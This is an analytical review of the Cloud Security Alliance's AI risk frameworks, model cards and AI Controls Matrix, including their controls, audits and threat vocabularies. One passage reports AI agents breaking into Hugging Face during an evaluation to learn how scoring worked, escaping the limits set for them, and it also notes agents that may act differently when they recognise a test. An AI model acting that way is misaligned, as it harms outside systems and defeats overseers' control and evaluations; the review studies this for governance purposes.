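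CSA then describes two scenarios. In "Effective Moderation", the safeguards work, moderators remove harmful posts more efficiently, and the main challenge is keeping up with changing language. In "Amplifying Bias", the training data is biased and few people check the model's decisions, so the platform treats some groups unfairly and loses its users' trust. To remedy this, CSA proposes auditing the data, being more open about the model's limits and having people review everything it flags.

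The choice of scenarios is a little strange. The bad one expands on the only risk with a medium likelihood, while the confusion of satire with misinformation, rated high on both counts, gets no scenario. CSA also doesn't estimate how much work the remedies would take. With the invented figures above, moderators would have to review 18,000 flagged posts each day, which would take 300 hours at a minute each and wouldn't catch the 1,000 violations that the model missed. The example ends before anyone revises a card, so it doesn't show whether full human review would lower the likelihood of bias from medium to low. It therefore never demonstrates the feedback loop, which is the main reason for combining the four pillars.

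### Résumés and an incident report

The Cloud Security Alliance also gives two shorter cases, in a format closer to Derczynski's, with sample prompts and outputs. In one, a user asks a hiring model what successful candidates have in common. In the sample output, most successful engineering candidates are Indian men who graduated between 2005 and 2015. CSA proposes removing signs of gender, age and nationality from the résumés used in training. This would help, but a developer would have to remove much more than three fields, since a graduation year indicates age and a university's name often indicates a country.

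In the other case, a user asks a model to write a report on a break-in to John Smith's mailbox on 30 September 2022. CSA treats the result as a disclosure of confidential information and proposes hiding the name and date. But the user learned nothing secret from the report, because they had typed both details into the prompt and the description of the software flaw came from public sources. Information could still leak if the user sent the report to people who shouldn't see those details, or if an outside company ran the model and kept the prompt, but CSA's case includes neither.

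One detail in the output, the version number of the company's email software (Microsoft Exchange 5.11.203), was in neither the prompt nor the public description. A real version number could help an attacker, and CSA doesn't mention it in its remedy. However, recent Exchange version numbers begin with 15, so the model may have made this one up, in which case the example shows a hallucination rather than a leak.

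### How well developers fill in the cards

The framework depends on developers completing these documents, and recent evidence is discouraging. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and about 75% had safety-specific content. The 75% figure is generous because it comes from a keyword search. The safety sections often contained only general warnings, with no account of how the model was tested. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

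In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) looked beyond the most popular models. They took 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and ran an OWASP tool that turns a model's page into a structured inventory. On average, the tool filled 19.5% of the model-card fields. It found a description of technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety assessment for 9.8%. These figures probably understate what developers wrote, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that it couldn't recognise one. Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction method may have affected the results.

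The same data gives a reason to doubt automation, CSA's preferred remedy. The tool identified the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, in 62% of cases. Software can copy a detail like that from a model's files, but a statement of limitations usually has to come from someone who has tested the model and is willing to write down where it fails.

Published scores are often incomplete too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate the answers. Filling in Socially Savvy's missing percentages would therefore be only a start. Companies can't count on the large developers to supply the other missing details. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and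 colleagues (2025) gave 13 of these developers an average score of 40 out of 100 and found them especially secretive about training data.

A company that builds its own models can still make CSA's framework work, because its managers can refuse to approve a model without a proper model card. A company that downloads or rents a model can't make the developer write one. It would have to run its own tests on the model before writing useful risk cards, and CSA says little about how to do that.

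### Mistakes in the appendix

The Cloud Security Alliance ends the paper with a guide to eight outside frameworks and laws, and describes several of them wrongly. It calls NIST's AI Risk Management Framework a proposal "still under development", but NIST had published version 1.0 in January 2023, and the same paper quotes the framework's list of what makes AI trustworthy.

CSA's appendix describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for resilience and recovery from disruptive events, but it sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, as CSA's own heading indicates. The appendix also gives version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework five core functions when it has six, and says the EU's AI Act would enter into force in June 2024, when the date was 1 August. These mistakes are still in Schwenger and Mittal's Chinese edition of 2025. They don't affect the four pillars, but they could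 mislead compliance officers, who are among the intended readers and the most likely to rely on the appendix.

### Two vocabularies in six weeks

For the risk cards in the July paper, the Cloud Security Alliance lists nine risk types: safety and ethical, security, societal, environmental, operational, regulatory and legal, financial, supply chain, and reputation. The cards don't use the nine threat categories from its threats taxonomy. For the résumé and incident-report cases, the Alliance uses a taxonomy that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, which has six risk areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation harms; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction, such as trusting a humanlike chatbot too much; and automation, access and environmental harms.

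The table applies all three lists to the same events. The labels are illustrative and do not come from CSA.

| Event | Threat category (June) | CSA risk type (July) | Weidinger risk area (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals a customer's address | Sensitive data disclosure | Security, or safety and ethical | Information hazards |
| A moderation model learns bias from its training data | Data poisoning | Safety and ethical | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
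| A thief copies a model's weights | Model theft | Security | None |
| A flood of requests stops the service | Denial of service | Security or operational | None |
| Training a model uses a great deal of electricity | None | Environmental | Automation, access and environmental harms |

CSA had good reason to go beyond the June list, which covers threats to a service and has no category for job losses or pollution. Weidinger and colleagues were concerned with harm to people and society, so they had little reason to include the theft of a company's model. But the two lists overlap on leaks, bias and misuse, and CSA doesn't explain how their terms correspond. A company that used the taxonomy for its security records and the model risk paper for its risk cards would have to match the terms itself. CSA could have linked the two papers by adding a field to the risk card for the threat category,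 where one applies.

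## How later CSA documents reused the terms

Within thirteen months, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) reused many of the taxonomy's terms in an auditable catalogue of controls. The working group behind the model risk paper began a sequel, *AI Model Cards and Data Sheets*. The CSA listed a draft on the group's page in early 2025 but does not seem to have published a finished version, which could have clarified which of two documents the group meant by "data sheet".

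On the same page, CSA invited volunteers to help with a paper on autonomous agents. It had already devoted a chapter to agents in *Securing LLM Backed Systems* (August 2024), a paper on authorisation, which means deciding who or what may take a given action in a system. The taxonomy, published two months before that paper, included agents only as one entry in its list of orchestrated services.

### What the AI Controls Matrix took over

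Daniele Catteddu, CSA's chief technology officer and one of the taxonomy's lead authors, presented the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in July 2025. His *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (2025) describes the matrix as 243 controls in 18 domains, building on the older *Cloud Controls Matrix*. A spreadsheet classifies each control by five attributes, and much of this classification comes from the taxonomy.

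| Attribute | Possible entries | What came from the 2024 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific, AI and cloud-related, cloud-specific | Nothing |
| Applicability and ownership | The companies responsible, across four layers: operations, model, orchestrated services, applications | The layers, which match four of the five asset groups |
| Architectural relevance | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data | Nothing directly, though "data" was the fifth asset group |
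| Lifecycle relevance | Preparation to service retirement | All six phases |
| Threat category | Nine categories | All nine, one of them with a new name |

These attributes provide links that the taxonomy lacked. A company worried about data poisoning can filter the spreadsheet for controls with that tag and see which phases to apply them in.

Burke and colleagues had listed the model's weights under data. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) more sensibly includes protecting them among the purposes of Model Security, the only domain with no counterpart in the cloud matrix.

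Catteddu renames the threat category "model failure/malfunctioning" to "Service Failures". The new name fits a crashed server better than a chatbot that invents a ninety-day returns period, since that chatbot is running normally. CSA still uses the old name for one of the controls, MDS-11, "Model Failure". The guidance for MDS-11 is mostly about keeping a service running, with backup models and automatic switching between them. It also suggests having several models vote on an answer, which might catch the invented returns period if the other models had read the policy correctly.

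The three impact categories are not among the five attributes, so a company can't filter for every control that protects confidentiality. The meaning of "impact" has also changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes model failure and model drift in its examples of impacts to consider when ranking incidents, whereas the taxonomy classed model failure as a threat.

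### Who is responsible for a control

Catteddu writes that CSA addressed the matrix's guidelines to the actors "defined in the taxonomy", but the 2024 taxonomy doesn't define them. Burke and colleagues had promised a table of responsibilities but left it out. Catteddu may have meant a different taxonomy. Chris Hughes's Resilient Cyber review, *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, describes an "LLM Taxonomy" tab in the matrix's spreadsheet that explains terms such as fine-tuning and data poisoning.

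The definitions are also on the download page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), which has five roles. For an online shop's chatbot, a *cloud service provider* would run the machines and a *model provider* would train the model. An *orchestrated service provider* would supply the platform that connects models to a company's systems, and an *application provider* would build the chatbot. The shop would be the *AI customer*, or the application provider if it built the chatbot itself.

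Ken Huang, another of the taxonomy's lead authors, singled out this division of responsibility when he described the matrix to ReversingLabs, a security firm. The division fills a real gap, but the boundary of the model provider role is unclear. CSA defines a model provider as a company that "develops, trains, and distributes" foundation or fine-tuned models. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own chat transcripts but never distributes it could reasonably conclude that the model provider's guidelines don't apply to it, although nobody else can protect those transcripts.

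The roles matter most when a company fills in the questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, where a "yes" about training data might cover only the examples the company added itself. CSA now publishes instructions for recording ownership and evidence in the answers. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) also has a section for justifying each answer, so a company can state which data its "yes" covers.

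The completed questionnaire is the basis for STAR for AI, the AI branch of CSA's public registry. STAR for AI keeps the cloud programme's two levels. Level 1 is a self-assessment, so customers still have to trust that the firm assessed itself carefully.

### One control from end to end

CSA added guidelines for each role in October 2025, and the 2026 versions show what a control involves in practice. For example, MDS-08, "Model Integrity Checks", requires companies to compare checksums of a model's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at least once a year, depending on the risk, or whenever the model changes hands. A checksum is a fingerprint of the kind that NIST suggests for datasets.

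The model provider, the orchestrated service provider and the application provider share the job of comparing checksums. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) also recommends that the model provider record a new checksum and version number every time it changes the model, and document them securely, for example in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

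The auditor then examines how the provider generates checksums, whether the algorithm is strong and who has access to the stored values. The auditor also looks for a checksum for every released version and for evidence that the provider checked the model after each transfer.

The deployment and delivery phase tags would suit this control, as would the threat tags for model manipulation and insecure supply chain. These tags are illustrative and do not come from CSA's spreadsheet. Whether to add a data poisoning tag is harder to decide, because a model that learned from poisoned data would pass the check every year. A company that filtered the matrix for data poisoning and found only this control would have very little protection against it.

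MDS-08 works well as a control because two auditors could look at the same evidence and agree. Other entries are less consistent. MDS-12, for example, covers the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The implementation guidelines mark it "Not Applicable" to model providers, but the auditing guidelines for the same providers contain six checks for it. A provider that followed the implementation guidelines would therefore have nothing to show an auditor for those checks.

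For one of those six checks, the auditing guidelines list "defensive distillation" among the protections an auditor might look for. This form of distillation is meant to make a model harder to fool, whereas the taxonomy treated distillation as a synonym for model theft.

CSA refers model providers to other organisations' vocabularies for kinds of attack. The guidance on MDS-06, which covers analysing attacks on a model, recommends NIST's AI 100-2 report as a "comprehensive reference" and MITRE ATLAS for attackers' methods. This is sensible, since both describe attacks more precisely than the nine threat categories. It also suggests that the categories now serve mainly as an index to the controls, and that security teams will use the other organisations' terms for detailed analysis.

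### Model cards survive, the other cards don't

Three controls in the Model Security domain cover documentation. MDS-03 requires a process for writing, approving and updating it, MDS-04 requires a baseline for its contents, and MDS-05 requires the provider to check that it matches the current model. The controls refer only to "model documentation", but the guidelines treat the model card as the standard form, so CSA recommends model cards without requiring them.

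CSA recommends twelve groups of fields for MDS-04. Several, such as intended uses, limitations, evaluation results and bias, also appeared in the model risk paper. The newer fields are more practical and include sample inputs and outputs, a named owner, a licence, a version number and a change log. The training data group covers field types and which fields are required or optional. These details suit a table of loan records, but a developer who trained a model on billions of web pages would struggle to provide them.

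The auditing guidelines go further than the model risk paper by telling the auditor to examine a sample of real model cards for completeness, accuracy and consistency. The model risk paper's example card, for Socially Savvy, would probably fail because it has no performance figures. The guidance on MDS-05 also addresses outdated cards, a weakness CSA admitted in 2024, by calling for a new check whenever the model, its interface or the software it depends on changes.

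A provider could still publish a model card with little detail. MDS-04 requires only a baseline, and the twelve groups are guidance on what to put in it. Under the audit instructions for that control, the auditor checks whether the provider has standard attributes and follows them, so a provider with five fields could argue that it complies. The customer would have to read the card to see how little it covers.

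The Model Security guidelines do not mention data sheets or risk cards. Some of the ideas appear under older names. In the audit domain, CSA asks providers to keep an inventory of AI risks and classify them by likelihood and impact, much as a risk card does. Auditors also check that incident teams rehearse their response to invented scenarios. This resembles scenario planning, except that the rehearsals begin from the point where something has already gone wrong. A company that adopted all four pillars in 2024 could reuse much of its work as evidence, but it would have to match the documents to the controls itself.

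### Version 1.1

CSA released version 1.1 of the matrix in June 2026, with 247 controls and 320 questions. Bregkou explains that CSA aligned the wording with version 4.1 of the *Cloud Controls Matrix*, whose 207 controls the AICM contains in full. The other 40 controls include 13 in Model Security. More than four-fifths of the AI matrix is therefore general cloud security, such as locking datacenters and revoking former employees' access. AI systems need these protections too, but the total of 247 overstates how much of the matrix is specific to AI.

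The spreadsheet still tags controls by lifecycle and threat, and Bregkou mentions no change to the nine threat categories. The Model Security domain dates from version 1.0, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists it as new. Bregkou's article could lead readers to this mistake because it calls the domain new in some places but dates it to version 1.0 in another.

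The release also compares the AICM with five sets of outside requirements. "No gap" means an AICM control has a full counterpart in the other document, and "full gap" means it has none.

| Compared with | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 (Germany's criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (a certification for AI agents) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
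| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These figures show how much of the AICM the other documents cover, but a company preparing for the EU AI Act needs to know which of the Act's duties it would still have to meet after adopting every AICM control. In 2025 Catteddu promised "reverse mappings" that would show this, but Bregkou's list of what comes with version 1.1 doesn't include any.

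Bregkou attributes 97 of the 104 full gaps with AIUC-1 to matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. The other seven are AI controls that only the AICM has. Bregkou describes one of them as "prompt-injection as a positive control", which presumably means a control against prompt injection. But the taxonomy uses the term in two senses, so a reader of both documents could interpret the phrase differently.

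### Agents and the nine threat categories

CSA has mostly used new terms for agents. *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates a system on how critical it is, how autonomously it acts, what it has permission to access, and how far damage could spread. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presented it as a response to agents, saying that uniform governance had failed to keep pace with them. A chatbot that issues refunds without approval would rate higher on autonomy and permissions than one that only answers questions about returns.

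CSA has linked the assessment to the AICM, so a company could use the four dimensions to decide how much protection a system needs and the matrix's tags to find the controls. CSA evidently didn't think the 2024 terms were enough to describe an agent. Its article *Levels of Autonomy* describes a "vocabulary gap", since "AI agent" can mean a chatbot whose suggestions a person reviews or a system that changes live software by itself. In June 2026 CSA added "Excessive Agency" to the criteria in RiskRubric, its risk rating for AI models. The auditing guidelines for the AICM use the same phrase, which OWASP had popularised for systems with more power or freedom than their task requires.

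The AICM has one control specifically about agents' boundaries, AIS-11. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." Under the auditing guidelines, an auditor of a model provider should find out whether the model can plan actions or call other programs, and then examine safeguards such as the model's ability to refuse requests. The control sets no minimum, so a provider could meet it with a very wide boundary.

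The nine threat categories describe some agent failures well. If a customer tricks the shop's agent into refunding a kettle it never sold, the threat is "model manipulation". If the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds hundreds of people by mistake, "model failure" fits, and "service failure" fits slightly less well. The categories fit much less well when an agent competently does something nobody wanted.

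OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the following month and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. Model manipulation is a poor fit because the agents acted on their own motive, not on an outsider's instructions. Service failure doesn't fit either, because the agents were effective. Loss of governance/compliance applies, because the agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set, but that label is broad enough to also cover a company that filed a compliance report late.

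For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion, which any security team would know how to record. It is harder to classify for OpenAI, because the Large Language Model Threats Taxonomy covers threats *to* an LLM service, and here the LLM service was the threat to somebody else. The AICM's auditing guidelines include "agent misbehavior" as an example of an impact. That term describes the event better than any of the taxonomy's nine categories, but the guidelines don't define it.

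CSA's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) separates familiar risks, such as data leaks, bias and misuse, from large and irreversible ones, such as the loss of human oversight. The annex will add controls for the second kind to the AICM. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving is supporting the work, which runs in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027. CSA planned to start by convening experts and defining a "control taxonomy", and to test the controls in pilot audits of real systems in 2027.

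The pilot audits would be an improvement on 2024, when Burke and colleagues reported no trial of their terms on real incidents. They will also be harder than confirming that a checksum matches, which an auditor can do in an afternoon. To confirm that people could stop a determined agent, somebody has to build a realistic test and make sure the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.

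### Outside assessments and rival schemes

In his review of the first version of the AICM, Hughes praises CSA for building on existing standards, finds the taxonomy tab useful for auditors who are new to LLMs, and calls the whole a "robust and coherent approach". He describes the spreadsheet but doesn't apply the controls to a system, so his review is good evidence that an experienced practitioner found the matrix clear, but weaker evidence that the controls work.

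Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (May 2026) is more critical about agents. It describes autonomous behaviour and loss of human oversight as failures that the AICM doesn't yet fully address, and calls the current control vocabulary unsuited to assessing them in real deployments. The poor fit of the Hugging Face break-in supports this criticism, but the article predates version 1.1.

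Outside the CSA, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* includes the 2024 taxonomy as one component of a severity score, under the name "Cloud Security Alliance LLM Taxonomy". A list of categories is awkward to use this way. Categories such as model theft and denial of service have no natural order or size, so the scorer has to supply the number. The system also has separate components for exposure to attacks and for weaknesses at different lifecycle stages, so a single flaw that lets someone steal a model could raise the score three times unless the scorer is careful.

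*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, has a different starting point. Each row is a class of AI asset, such as the platforms that run AI workloads. The columns are the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each cell describes the controls or tools for one function and one class of asset.

This layout makes some gaps easier to see. If a company protected its chatbot's platform well but had no way to detect an intruder there, the "detect" cell in that row would be empty. In the AICM, the company would have to filter the controls and notice that something was missing from the results. The AICM is more useful for getting proof from suppliers, because its controls come with questions, auditing guidelines and a public registry. A small company could reasonably use the grid to find its weak spots and the AICM's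 questionnaire to ask its suppliers about them.
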